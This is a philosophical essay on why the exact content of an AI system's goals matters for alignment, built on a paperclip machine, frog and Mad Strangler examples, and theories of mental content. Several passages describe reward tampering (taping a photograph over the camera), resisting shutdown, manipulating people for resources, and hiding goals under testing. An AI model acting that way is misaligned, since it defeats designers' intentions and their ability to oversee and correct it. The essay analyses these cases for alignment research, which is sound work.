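# Why the precise content of an AI system's values matters for value alignment

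## Values, goals and what they are about

Value alignment is the attempt to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose goals match the ones people intend them to have. Every goal is about something in particular, such as winning a game of chess or having more paperclips. Alignment therefore depends on exactly what a system's goal is about, and two goals that sound almost the same can lead a system to act quite differently.

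In *Machines learning values* (2020), the philosopher Steve Petersen describes a machine whose designers want paperclips and reward it whenever its cameras show gigantic piles of them. The machine tapes a high-resolution photograph of paperclips in front of its camera and collects the reward from then on without making any paperclips. A machine that understood its own design could skip the photograph and inject a digital image of paperclips downstream of the camera. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which electric current directly stimulated the reward centres of mouse brains. A system that wireheads takes control of the reward signal, or of the inputs to it, instead of doing what the designers meant the signal to indicate.

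Whether the machine achieved its goal depends on what the goal was. If the goal was to make paperclips, the machine failed and may also have fooled itself, but if the goal was to receive images of paperclips, it succeeded with very little effort. The story fits both descriptions, and Petersen builds an argument about the difficulty of alignment on cases like it. But asking whether the machine succeeded only makes sense if a machine can have a goal.

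### What it takes to have a value

Petersen contrasts the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the paperclip example and clearly has values, with Jupiter's Great Red Spot, which clearly has none. Bees, amoebas and robot vacuum cleaners fall in between, and philosophers have no agreed theory for sorting them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held account identifies a desire with a disposition to act. On this account, to want tea is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will get it. The account includes belief because otherwise a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure or to judgements about what is good, and the philosopher Galen Strawson holds that only a conscious being can desire anything.

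Petersen sidesteps most of this. He points out that a powerful system that behaves as though it valued paperclips above everything is no less dangerous if philosophers conclude that it has no genuine values. He settles for functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role between a system's inputs, its internal processing and its outputs. In *Desire*, Pettit (1998) describes the same approach to human wanting, which identifies desire by its role, together with belief, in producing action, and leaves feelings aside.

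An obvious objection is that this lets us attribute values to almost anything. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, considers the objection using the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. It should then stay put, and it does. Dennett answers that this attribution gives us no predictive power, since we already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, treating the thing as a rational agent is often the only practical way to predict it. Doing so helps much less with a thermostat, since an engineer who knows the mechanism gains little by saying that it "wants" the room warmer.

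Petersen adapts the thermostat example to paperclips. An ordinary paperclip machine "wants" to bend wire when it "believes" that wire is coming in, yet nobody thinks it really has the goal of making paperclips. Following Dennett, Petersen explains that this is because the machine is not resourceful. It fails to make paperclips if the wire is fed in slightly wrong or the power is cut. Suppose the machine is then improved step by step, so that it fetches more wire when it senses that it is running low, guards itself against being switched off, and tests new designs to see whether they raise its output. By the time it can also coax people into supplying it with raw material, Petersen thinks a functionalist should grant that it literally wants to make paperclips.

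The outcome depends less and less on any one route to it as the series goes on. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, points out that one can predict that an animal will go after a rabbit *somehow*, without knowing how, even though each movement also has a deeper mechanical explanation. A value, or goal, in the functional sense is a state that steers a system's behaviour towards some outcome across varied circumstances, whether or not the system has a mind. There is no sharp point at which a machine acquires one.

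Resourcefulness shows that a machine is steering towards something, but it can leave open what. The machine with the photograph is resourceful too.

### Final and instrumental values

Petersen distinguishes instrumental values, which a system pursues as a means to something else, from final values, which it pursues for their own sake. Petersen's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself and came to treat its queen as worth more than its knights. Keeping the queen is an instrumental value for AlphaZero and winning is the final one, so it gives up the queen when doing so wins the game. Human values form similar chains, which we can trace by asking "why?". We want money for a holiday, the holiday to relax, and relaxation to feel good, but we have no further reason for wanting to feel good.

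Measurements of piece values in chess support this. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) estimates them from the outcomes of games that the program played against itself at one second per move. In ordinary chess, a knight is worth 3.05 pawns and a queen 9.5, close to the values beginners are taught. Under altered rules that make pawns more mobile, the estimates are quite different, even though winning matters just as much. *PAWN* (2026) obtains a much lower figure for the queen, 5.14 pawns, from evaluations by the chess engine Stockfish. It suggests that this is because Stockfish's scores follow the chances of a win, draw or loss rather than a count of material, so once a player is already a knight or bishop down, further losses change the expected result less and less. If that is right, the low figure is what we should expect when the queen is valued as a means to winning, and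 so only for how much it improves the expected result.

The distinction matters for the paperclip machine because something valued only as a means loses its value when it no longer serves the end. Suppose the machine values images of paperclips only as evidence that it has made some. A photograph of paperclips taped to its camera lens is then useless to it, because the photograph isn't evidence that it has made any. If the machine values the images for their own sake, the photograph is as good as real paperclips, and the machine has no further standard by which to judge the trick a mistake.

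### Content and satisfaction conditions

The content of a value is what the value is about, so valuing paperclips differs in content from valuing images of them. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, explain aboutness by contrasting a belief about icebergs with an iceberg, which is not about anything. They add that a person can want a two-ton diamond even if no such diamond exists or ever will. What the person wants can't be the idea of the diamond, because they already have that idea and still don't have the diamond.

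A value's satisfaction condition is what must be true for the value to be fulfilled. *Desire's Own Reasons* gives the simplest version of the rule for desires, that a desire for *x* is satisfied if and only if *x* obtains. Values with different satisfaction conditions differ in content. For example, the goal of making paperclips differs in content from the goal of receiving images of paperclips, since either can be fulfilled without the other. Values can also differ in content when the same outcome would fulfil both. In an example of Dennett and Haugeland's, I may hope that Jones will marry my sister without hoping that the Mad Strangler will, although Jones is in fact the Mad Strangler and a single wedding would fulfil both descriptions. For alignment, the satisfaction condition is usually the part of a value's content that matters, because it determines which outcomes fulfil the value.

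Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) argue in *Getting what you want* that we can't infer a desire's satisfaction condition from the words people use to report it. In their example, Millie is eating a chocolate chip cookie and says that she wants to drink some milk, but that the milk in the refrigerator is spoiled. She could drink it, but she doesn't. They reason that people are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires. If any drink of milk would satisfy Millie's desire, she would be disposed to drink the spoiled milk, which is the only milk she believes she can get. She isn't, so her desire has a narrower satisfaction condition than the sentence "I want to drink milk" suggests.

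One could reply that the sentence is false and that Millie wants *fresh* milk. Grant and Phillips-Brown test this by asking what a speaker has to take back. A woman who lives just outside the city limits and says "I live in Paris" must withdraw the claim when pressed. Millie doesn't have to withdraw anything, because she wants milk and also wants fresh milk. The test seems fair, but it matters little here, since even the objector agrees that the words "drink milk" do not give the satisfaction condition. Words can also be more specific than the desire they describe. Dennett gives the example of a diner who asks for baked beans and hears the waiter reply, "How many?" Any exact number would be more specific than what the diner wanted.

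### Training by reward

Designers of learning systems often do not write a goal into the system at all. They train the system by reward, a method known as reinforcement learning, and a goal may form along the way. Stripped down, the procedure goes like this:

1. The designers write a rule that turns what happens into a number. For the paperclip machine, the rule gives a high number when the camera images contain many paperclips.
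2. The system receives an observation and acts on it. The mapping from situations to actions is its policy, which at the start may be close to random.
3. The rule computes the number, called the reward, and the training algorithm receives it.
4. The algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely.
5. The cycle repeats, perhaps millions of times, until the designers stop it and put the system to use.

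Rewards often come late, as in chess, where the result comes only at the end of the game. Many systems therefore also learn a value function, which estimates the total reward that will follow from a given situation. A chess position will usually get a higher estimate if the player still has their queen. "Value" is a technical term here and does not have the sense defined above.

"Goal" has at least four meanings in this procedure, and switching between them causes a lot of confusion.

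| What people call "the goal" | In the paperclip machine |
| --- | --- |
| The reward signal | The number that arrives at each step |
| The rule that computes it | The program that turns camera images into that number |
| The goal the system acquires | Whatever outcome the trained machine steers towards |
| The intended goal | Plenty of real paperclips |

With the taped photograph, the rule runs exactly as written and the number is high, but there are no paperclips, so the last line of the table no longer matches the first two. If a machine overwrote the number in its own memory, the signal would no longer match the rule either. The acquired goal is hard to identify because it is a fact about the trained system, if it is a fact at all, and can't be found in the program that computes the reward.

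Standard descriptions tend not to distinguish the reward signal used in training from the goal of the trained system. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, follows the field's main textbook in writing that the reward signal defines the agent's goal. This is harmless as a description of the problem the training algorithm works on, but as a claim about what the finished system pursues, it is a hypothesis that could be false. According to Petersen, Bostrom similarly holds that a reinforcement learner only ever improves its estimates of instrumental values, while its final value stays fixed as the reward function.

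Gabriel divides the alignment problem into a technical part, how to get values into a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do, and a normative part, which values those should be. He doubts that the two can be cleanly separated, since a method built on maximising reward may suit some moral theories better than others. The question of what content a system's values have belongs mainly to the technical part, and it arises whatever goal the designers have chosen, whether human happiness or paperclips. In this sense, a system is aligned when the final values it has acquired have the same content as the intended goal, or close enough to it.

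### Indeterminacy and underdetermination

We may be unable to say what the paperclip machine's goal was for either of two reasons. A candidate content is any content that fits everything known about a system so far. A value's content is indeterminate when there is no fact about which candidate is the right one, and underdetermined when the available evidence doesn't show which is right, though there may be a fact.

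Millie's case illustrates underdetermination. A friend who has only seen her drink fresh milk cannot tell whether spoiled milk would do, but her dispositions settle the question, and offering her a spoiled carton would reveal the answer. Dennett and Haugeland's soft-drink machine illustrates indeterminacy. It accepts American quarters, and it goes into the same internal state for a quarter and for a good enough slug. They hold that no fact about the mechanism itself makes it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters-or-slugs, and that only the intentions of the people who build, own and use it do. The machine's state detects something rather than steering towards it, but a goal can be indeterminate in the same way.

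Further tests can resolve underdetermination but not indeterminacy, which goes away only if someone changes the system or its connections to the world. The contrast owes much to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he held that two translations of a language might differ and yet be equally correct, which would leave a translator nothing further to find out.

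Engineers could offer the paperclip machine a choice between a spool of wire and a sharper photograph. If it consistently chose the wire, that would count against the idea that it values only the images. But it might choose the wire on some days and the photograph on others, and nothing in its workings might make either choice a mistake. Dennett thinks that even people are sometimes like this, so that there is no fact about exactly which desires they have. He adds that when and why this happens is an objective matter.

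## The argument from indeterminate content to misalignment

Philosophers often discuss indeterminate content using a simpler example than the paperclip machine, a frog catching flies. The frog snaps at small dark things that move past it, many of which are flies. If a small dark metal ball moves past, the frog snaps at that too and swallows it. Some state in the frog's brain links the sight of the ball to the snap, but it isn't obvious what that state represents.

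### The frog and the metal ball

Philosophers usually trace the case to *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, by Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959). They report that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move, but will leap at any object that is the size of an insect or worm and moves like one. A bit of dangled meat easily fools it. To find out what the eye passes on to the brain, they recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve while using magnets to move objects around the inside of an aluminium hemisphere in front of the frog. One group of fibres responded to small dark objects with curved edges. These fibres stayed silent when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye, but responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph. The fibres were silent again when the experimenters fixed the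 object to the photograph and moved both together.

Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". Their rule for saying what a fibre measures is to find the quality that excites it most and name that quality. But the objects in the published recordings were black disks and strips, so "bug" and "small dark thing that moves in jerks" both fit what excited these fibres.

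Petersen lists several things the frog's state might have been about, including a spot on the retina, a small dark flying thing, a fly, food and an aid to survival. Whether the frog made a mistake depends on which it was. The frog was wrong to snap at the ball if the state was about flies, but right if it was about small dark moving things, because the ball is one. The ball doesn't distinguish between all the candidates, so the table adds a small edible beetle and a fly that carries a deadly infection.

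| What the frog's state is about | Snap at a metal ball | Snap at an edible beetle | Snap at an infected fly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A spot on the retina | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A small dark moving thing | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A fly | Mistake | Mistake | Correct |
| Food | Mistake | Correct | Correct, if an infected fly is still food |
| An aid to survival | Mistake | Correct | Mistake |
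| A fly or a metal ball | Correct | Mistake | Correct |

The frog's state can be wrong even on the undemanding reading that it is about small dark moving things. This reading differs from "a spot on the retina" only when the eye registers a spot and nothing is there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), the philosopher Karen Neander favours the "small dark moving thing" reading, and a frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. Error matters to philosophers because many of them regard the capacity for it as essential to being about anything at all. Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* quotes Fred Dretske as saying that a system's power to get things right gives it "something approximating meaning" only if it can also get them wrong.

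Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that evolution doesn't settle the matter, even though the frog's eye evolved to find it something. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he supposed that in the frog's surroundings all flies are small dark moving things and all small dark moving things are flies. Snapping at either would then have brought the frog's ancestors the same benefit, so we could equally well say the eye evolved to detect either. The supposition is unrealistic, but dropping it doesn't help much. The frog's ancestors did well because their eyes responded to small dark moving things, because this got them something to swallow, and because what they swallowed fed them and kept them alive. Each of these helped spread the trait, so each has some claim to be what the eye is for.

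*Darwin and Disjunction* replies that evolutionary biology isn't so indifferent to descriptions. A state looks like the solution to a survival problem only under particular descriptions of what it represents, and research on foraging depends on this. That may well be so, but specialists who agree on the facts about the frog still choose different descriptions. Neander chooses "small dark moving thing", Ruth Millikan chooses "frog food" and Manolo Martínez chooses something like "fly". Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes a consensus that no proposal so far is convincing, then offers a new one.

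### Distance and disjunction

Part of the uncertainty is about where the content lies on a causal chain. For example, a fly reflects light, the light makes a spot on the retina, and the spot sets off a signal to the brain. Content is proximal if it is the signal at the sensor, intermediate if it is the object that caused the signal, and distal if it is the purpose or intention behind them. The content of human perception clearly lies beyond the sensor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if you saw a chair across the room as a pattern of light, you wouldn't try to walk over and sit on it.

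With simpler creatures it is harder to tell. Dretske's example is a kind of ocean bacterium that lives without oxygen. Each one contains tiny magnets that pull it towards magnetic north, which in its home waters takes it down into oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can lead it upwards to its death. If the bacterium's magnets indicate oxygen-free conditions, they misled it, but if they indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they worked perfectly. Dretske points out that a second sense would not settle the question. Even if the bacterium could also find the sediment by detecting dim light, its state might still be about "magnetic north or reduced light" rather than the sediment.

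That last candidate is a disjunction, a list joined by "or", and disjunctions cause trouble at any distance from the sensor. The trouble is easiest to see in the crudest theory of content, on which a state is about whatever causes it. Suppose cats usually cause Joan to believe that there is a cat nearby, and one evening a small fox causes the same belief. Intuitively, she made a mistake. But on the crude theory her belief was about cats-or-small-foxes, since both cause it, and so it was true. The theory leaves no room for such mistakes, because anything that causes a belief becomes part of its content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Fodor gave this disjunction problem its best-known form in 1984. The entry's example is a state that both dogs and blows to the head can cause. A theory of content has to explain why that state is about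 dogs rather than dogs-or-blows-to-the-head.

Distance and disjunction are separate problems. Even if we knew the frog's state was about an object in the world, we would not know whether it was about flies or flies-or-metal-balls, because a fly and a metal ball can pass at the same distance from the frog's eye. And if we ruled out all disjunctions, the state could still be about the spot on the retina.

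Artiga adds that a single object has many properties, any of which could be the one that matters. Artiga's main example is the dragonfly. It has neurons that fire only when a target of the right size moves in the right direction, and it then catches its prey 95% of the time. The prey is a mosquito, but it is also black, small and nutritious. Sorting the candidates this way puts "fly" and "food" at the same point in the frog's causal chain, since one object is both, whereas Petersen places food further along. The difference doesn't matter much for alignment, because under either sorting one candidate can be present without another.

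Artiga takes the disjunction problem less seriously than the others. Pellets played no part in the evolution of dragonflies, so a critic who proposes that dragonfly neurons represent "mosquito or pellet" might as well propose "mosquito or flying pig". Telling natural categories from contrived ones is a problem for philosophy in general, and it seems unfair to make theories of content solve it. This argument is more persuasive about flying pigs than about pellets, because a pellet of the right size and speed would presumably set off the same neurons as a mosquito. A category that looks contrived to us can still be the one that a particular sensor detects. "Paperclips or good photographs of paperclips" would be an odd thing for a person to want, but it is a natural enough category for a machine whose only input is a single camera.

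### From seeing to wanting

The frog's state, as described so far, represents how things are. Petersen thinks philosophers have concentrated too much on such states, and that the same uncertainty affects states that direct a system's behavior. For example, several different things could count as fulfilling the frog's urge to snap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a desire for food normally starts a chain of events, from bodily movements through eating and the uptake of nutrients to greater biological fitness. Any of these could be what the desire is for.

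Petersen applies this to the paperclip machine's reward. The directive the machine receives could be about the images that trigger the reward (proximal), the paperclips in those images (intermediate) or whatever the designers intend (distal). The goal it forms could also be about any of these.

Under ordinary conditions, all three goals lead the machine to bend wire. But if the camera breaks, a machine whose goal is paperclips can keep making them, while one whose goal is images has to get the camera working first. If the designers decide they have enough paperclips, a machine whose goal is to do what they intend would stop, but one whose goal is simply more paperclips would have no reason to. So even a goal that really is about paperclips could turn out badly. Petersen remarks that a superintelligent machine whose only goal was paperclips would be no less dangerous for having a completely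 predictable final goal.

Training need not distinguish between these goals. *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution* describes Fodor's similar argument about natural selection. A biologist has to run further experiments to find out which of many correlated traits made some animals do better than others, and natural selection involves no such experiments. Fodor held that much the same is true of learning. He went on to conclude that natural selection explains nothing, which is much harder to accept, but his point about correlated traits doesn't depend on that conclusion. A training algorithm strengthens whatever led to reward. If paperclips and images of paperclips always appeared together during training, there was never a case where having one as a goal rather than the other would have changed the reward.

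### The argument step by step

Petersen does not number the steps of his argument. Spelled out, and with instructions and observed behaviour added to the rewards that he discusses, it goes like this:

1. Whether a system stays aligned in situations that nobody has tested depends on what its final values are about.
2. The system's rewards, instructions, observed behaviour and machine state fit several candidate contents.
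3. These candidates come apart when the system becomes more capable or its circumstances change.
4. Some of them then lead to outcomes that the designers would firmly reject.

Therefore, good reward and good behaviour do not by themselves secure alignment.

"Machine state" in premise 2 means whatever an engineer would find by looking inside the system. Petersen holds that this is typically not enough to determine the content of the system's values.

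Invented numbers can illustrate premise 3. Suppose that a machine can make 100 paperclips a day and at first has no other way to affect what its camera sees. A machine whose goal is paperclips and one whose goal is images of paperclips will both make 100 a day and receive the same reward, however long the designers watch. Now suppose that both learn to use tape. Bending wire still produces 100 paperclips and an image of 100, while taping up a photograph produces no paperclips and an image of 10,000. The first machine keeps bending wire, but the second tapes up a photograph. Both are still in the factory where the designers tested them. A gain in capability can turn a familiar situation into an untested one, because the system now has options that it lacked during testing.

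The argument works only if a single candidate goal fits everything known about the system, differs from the intended goal somewhere outside the tests, and leads to something bad where it differs. It isn't enough to show that the evidence leaves some candidates open and that some conceivable goals are disastrous, because the tests may have ruled out every harmful candidate. The remaining candidates could then differ from one another without giving the designers anything to fear, just as it doesn't matter whether the frog's state is about flies or about insects in general.

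Premise 2 also means different things depending on why the evidence fits several candidates. If the content is merely underdetermined, the machine may want images without anyone knowing it. If the content is indeterminate, premise 1 has to be about the range of candidates that the value leaves open, since what a machine does can hardly depend on a fact that doesn't exist. The argument still works with this change. The machine's internal workings will determine what it does when it comes across the tape, and neither choice would be a mistake by its own standard, so the designers can't rely on it to notice an error and correct itself.

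Petersen has grown more sympathetic to Dennett's view that there is no determinate fact about the frog's content and that this is not a serious problem, which is probably right for frogs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bergman holds a similar view, comparing the frog's indeterminacy to ordinary vagueness and seeing good reasons to think that it doesn't extend to human beliefs and desires. If capable machines are more like humans than frogs in this respect, the argument has to rest on underdetermination. That is probably the safer basis anyway, because it requires only that designers can be ignorant of a goal and doesn't depend on a disputed claim about frogs.

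The argument doesn't show that misalignment is likely, because its premises would be true whether training produced a harmful candidate in one system in a million or in nine out of ten. Good behaviour can still be evidence of alignment, since every test that a system passes counts against the goals that would have made it fail. The argument also doesn't show that the problem is insoluble, and Petersen proposes blending many simple goals into one as a remedy.

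### How this differs from other worries

A more familiar worry is that human values are too complex to write down. Petersen cites Bostrom's observation that philosophers can't agree on how to paraphrase happiness in other abstract terms, let alone in terms a computer could use. By contrast, designers can describe a paperclip to a fraction of a millimetre, and the machine may still end up valuing images of paperclips. The two worries are connected because complexity leads designers to train systems instead of programming their values directly, and designers who train a system don't write down the goal it ends up with.

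People also disagree about which values to give a powerful system, which Petersen treats as a separate problem. A single designer who had no doubts about what to aim for would not face this problem but would still have to worry about the photograph. A method that gave machines exactly the goals we chose would not help a divided public choose them.

The argument applies even to systems that hide nothing. Others fear that a system will hide its goals, behaving well under test so that it can pursue something else later. To do that, a system needs a goal to protect, some grasp of what its overseers want to see, and a reason to conceal the difference. The frog has none of these, and the paperclip machine doesn't need them, since it can tape up its photograph in full view. It could even honestly report that it wants more paperclips, and we would still have to ask what it meant by "paperclips".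 Hidden goals would make premise 2 easier to satisfy, because almost any goal is compatible with good behaviour if the system has reason to behave well for now.

### Does content matter, or only behaviour?

An engineer might reject premise 1 by arguing that only what a system does matters, not what its values are about. Petersen seems to concede this when he allows that a dangerous machine is no safer if philosophers deny that it has real values. If we can ignore whether its values are real, the engineer can fairly ask why we can't also ignore what they are about.

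The strength of the engineer's objection depends on which behaviour the engineer means. Behaviour up to now can't be all that matters, since the machine that wants paperclips and the machine that wants images behaved identically until they learned to use tape. The objection is much stronger if the engineer means behaviour in every possible situation, because someone with a complete list of what a machine would do could judge its safety without mentioning a goal. But nobody has such a list. Ascribing a goal to a machine is a short guess about the whole list, and the guess is useful if it correctly predicts behaviour that nobody has yet seen.

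To test what a frog is thinking about, Petersen imagines two frogs in a place with more metal balls than flies. One keeps snapping as before, and the other moves to a pasture with more flies. Petersen thinks the frog that moves is more plausibly thinking about flies and noticing that it isn't getting any. We could have predicted the move if we had taken the frog to want flies, but not if we had taken it to want small dark moving things, since it already had plenty of those. Prediction can also favour the less flattering reading. The frogs that Lettvin and colleagues describe would starve among motionless food, which we should expect if their snapping is about small moving things, but which is hard to explain if it is about food.

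A story by the philosopher Paul Pietroski, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, makes the point about desire. Creatures called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the rising sun or some red flowers. This happens to take them out of the valley where predators called snorf hunt at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Everything these kimu have done so far fits both a desire to see red and a desire to avoid snorf. But if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, Pietroski expects that the kimu would eagerly join them. Anyone who thought the kimu wanted to avoid snorf would have predicted the opposite.

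The kimu also show a limit of the reply. On Millikan's theory, a state's content depends on what the state did for a creature's ancestors, so the kimu's state represents the absence of snorf. Carolyn Price defends this verdict because avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing something red. Perhaps it is, but for alignment we need to know where the kimu will go when the flag goes up. The same problem arises if we say that a machine's goal is about paperclips because its designers meant it to be. Taping up the photograph would then count as a mistake, but that wouldn't stop the machine from doing it. Content that comes only from history or from someone else's intentions may suit other purposes, but Premise 1 needs content that bears on what the system will do next.

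Another difficulty is that goals predict behaviour only in combination with beliefs. Suppose a machine sits in front of a taped-up photograph of paperclips. It may want images, or it may want paperclips and mistake the photograph for a pile of them. We can test this by showing the machine that it is looking at a photograph, since a machine that wants paperclips should then take it down. But suppose a frog keeps snapping at metal balls however many it swallows. "It wants flies and always mistakes balls for them" and "it wants small dark moving things" might predict exactly the same snaps forever. The engineer would then be right that choosing between these explanations makes no practical difference. This barely weakens premise 1, however, because explanations that never predict different behaviour never predict different outcomes for the designers either.

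The reply therefore succeeds where candidates differ in what they would make a system do, which are the cases that matter for alignment. It doesn't establish which candidate is correct. While several candidates fit the evidence, the engineer has rival predictions, which are mainly useful for showing where to look. Someone who has considered both images and paperclips as candidates has a reason to leave tape lying around in the factory, but no such reason to repaint the walls.

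Premise 1 is also only the claim that alignment *depends* on what a system's final values are about, so other factors can matter too. A machine that really wants paperclips may still wreck the factory because it has a false belief about how the furnace works. The premise applies only to systems resourceful enough for their goals to be a good guide to their behaviour.

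## What could make a goal be about one thing rather than another

A theory of content explains what makes a state be about one thing rather than another. Philosophers have mostly built such theories for perceptions and beliefs, but we can also ask what each one implies about goals. A useful theory would let us determine whether the machine that taped a photograph in front of its camera had a goal about paperclips or about images of them, ideally before it acted.

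### Causes and information

On the crudest causal theory, a state is about whatever causes it, which leaves no room for mistakes. Dretske's improvement starts from what he calls indication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state indicates a condition if the condition holds and, given the right background circumstances, is certain to hold whenever the state occurs. Indication can't be wrong, because a state that occurs without the condition doesn't indicate it. So Dretske proposed in 1986 that a state represents whatever it has the *function* of indicating. A stuck fuel gauge still has the function of indicating how much fuel is left, so we can call its reading an error.

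Suppose the paperclip machine has an internal state that comes on when its camera shows a big pile of paperclips, and that the machine works to keep this state on. In the factory, the state indicated a pattern in the camera image and, through it, a pile of paperclips, so its function could be to indicate either. Dretske faced the same problem with his magnetic bacteria, and responded that a creature can determinately represent the more distant thing only if it can learn new ways of detecting it.

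For example, the machine might learn to weigh the output bin, then to listen for paperclips dropping into it, and later to read the factory's stock records. If its sensors were fixed, we could always say that the state was about "this image pattern or that weight". But a machine that can keep learning has no fixed list of signals, and Dretske thought this rules out a merely disjunctive content. The signals have the paperclips in common. Such a machine would also have a practical reason to distrust the photograph, since the scales under the bin would read zero.

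Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, credits the philosopher Peter Schulte with an alternative to this view, on which the list of signals the state is about changes as the creature learns more. Dretske's requirement seems to deny determinate content to perceptions that a creature is born with, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general rule.

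Training raises a further difficulty. If a machine's reward depends on camera images of its paperclip bin, it may learn to weigh the bin because a heavier bin predicts a fuller image. The image, rather than the paperclips, could then be what all its signals have in common. A newly learned signal is about a distant object only if the learning depended on that object, as a frog's learning might depend on whether it actually gets fed.

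Fodor's own theory picks out what a thought is about by asking which of its causes depend on which. Cows on a dark night may sometimes make people think "horse", but Fodor held that the thought is still about horses, because cows cause it only because horses do, and not the other way round. By the same reasoning, the photograph is a mistake if it triggers the machine's state only because real paperclips do. The theory is less help in choosing between the paperclips and the image. If manufacturers began making paperclips that looked like buttons, paperclips would no longer trigger the state, but the old image pattern still would. So, at least for a machine with a single camera, paperclips seem to trigger the state only because the image does, which would make the state about the image.

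### Selection by training

Theories based on biological function instead tie a state's content to its function, which is whatever the state did in the past that explains why selection kept it. Evolution is the usual example of selection, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that David Papineau and Dretske also count learning, and that Justin Garson counts processes that merely retain some things and discard others. Training by reward seems to count as selection too, because the algorithm strengthens some patterns of behaviour at the expense of others.

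Papineau's version applies directly to goals. He holds that a desire is satisfied by the effect that led selection to favour it. So the machine's goal is about whatever effect explains why training strengthened that goal. Unfortunately, the explanation has many links. The machine bent wire, the pile grew, the camera image changed, the rule computed a higher number, and the algorithm strengthened whatever had led to that number.

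The desire for food raised the same difficulty, and Papineau later suggested choosing the most immediate effect that belongs to the desire itself. For the machine, that might be bent wire, which is neither of our original candidates.

Neander's approach is more helpful here. She holds that the frog's eye responds to a pattern of light as a means of responding to the moving thing that reflects it, and not vice versa, so the frog's state is about the thing. She proposed this for perception, but we can also ask whether the machine's training favoured producing images as a means to paperclips, or paperclips as a means to images. The reward rule took only images as input, so the machine would have earned nothing for making paperclips with the lens covered, but plenty if a good photograph of paperclips had been placed in front of the lens, even if it had made none. The paperclips were the means,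 so this approach suggests that the goal is about images.

Selection can therefore favour one of two contents that always earned reward together, but only in a limited sense. It favours images because of what the reward rule *would* have rewarded if only one of the two had occurred, and the machine may have ended up steering towards something else. Imagine two machines with identical training records. In one, training strengthened a state that makes it bend wire whatever the camera shows, and in the other, a state that makes it do anything that fills the camera's view. Only the second will use the tape, even though their histories give us no reason to assign them different goals.

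We could also treat the designers' choice as the selection that matters. They would have scrapped a machine that produced splendid images and no paperclips, so they selected for paperclips. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) raises the same issue with an imaginary neural network called SmartCredit, which gives a mortgage applicant, Lucie, a score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank replies that the network was trained on millions of old cases, in which it learned to reproduce the scores that human assessors had given. With other training data, the same program could have classified people's political affiliations instead. But the history that connects 550 to creditworthiness also connects it to "what a human assessor would have said", and these differ wherever the assessors were wrong. The bank selected SmartCredit to measure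 creditworthiness, while the training algorithm selected it to agree with the assessors.

On Millikan's theory, the content of a representation is what had to be true for the system that uses it to succeed in its usual way. For the frog this is the presence of food, but critics point out that the food also had to be uninfected, with no crow nearby, which seems far too specific. Millikan replies that the signals reaching the frog's eye don't carry information about crows or infections as they do about food, so these can't be part of the content. If the same reply applies to the machine, its goal can't be about what its designers intend unless it can detect their intentions. This restriction is sensible, but it excludes the content the designers would most like the goal to have.

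All these theories make content depend on history, and Davidson's story of Swampman shows how far this can separate content from behaviour. A freak collision of particles produces a perfect physical copy of Davidson, who talks and acts exactly as he would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard theories based on selection imply that Swampman has no beliefs or desires, because nothing ever selected his states for anything. Papineau replies that merely possible creatures don't count against a theory of how minds work in the actual world. That may be right, but if a faulty disk happened to write exactly the numbers that make up a trained paperclip machine, the copy's lack of history would not make it any safer.

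### Interpretation and the machine in Panama

Dennett, Davidson and David Lewis each held a version of the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that the best interpretation of it would assign. They differ over what makes an interpretation good. Dennett stresses successful prediction. Davidson requires an interpreter to find the subject largely rational and mostly right about the world, and Lewis adds that natural categories are better candidates for content than contrived ones.

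Once the machine has taped up the photograph, an interpreter has a good reason to say that it wants images of paperclips. If it wanted actual paperclips, its behaviour would make sense only if it believed that the photograph showed a real pile, even though it had put the photograph there itself. A desire for images explains the behaviour without this bizarre belief.

Before the machine finds the tape, the factory records fit both interpretations. An interpretationist can reply that the best interpretation has to fit everything the machine *would* do, including with tape. This view suits alignment better than a theory based on history, because it ties content to future behaviour. But if the machine's dispositions are mixed, several interpretations may be equally good, and the theory then implies that there is no further fact about which is right.

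What counts as a mistake for a system can depend on its surroundings, even when its mechanism stays the same. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) gives the example of a soft-drink machine that accepts American quarters and is moved to Panama. The machine can't tell an American quarter from a suitable slug or a Panamanian quarter-balboa, so it goes into the same internal state for all three. Accepting a quarter-balboa was an error in the United States, but it is correct in Panama, where the machine's job is to sell drinks for balboas and an American quarter counts as a slug.

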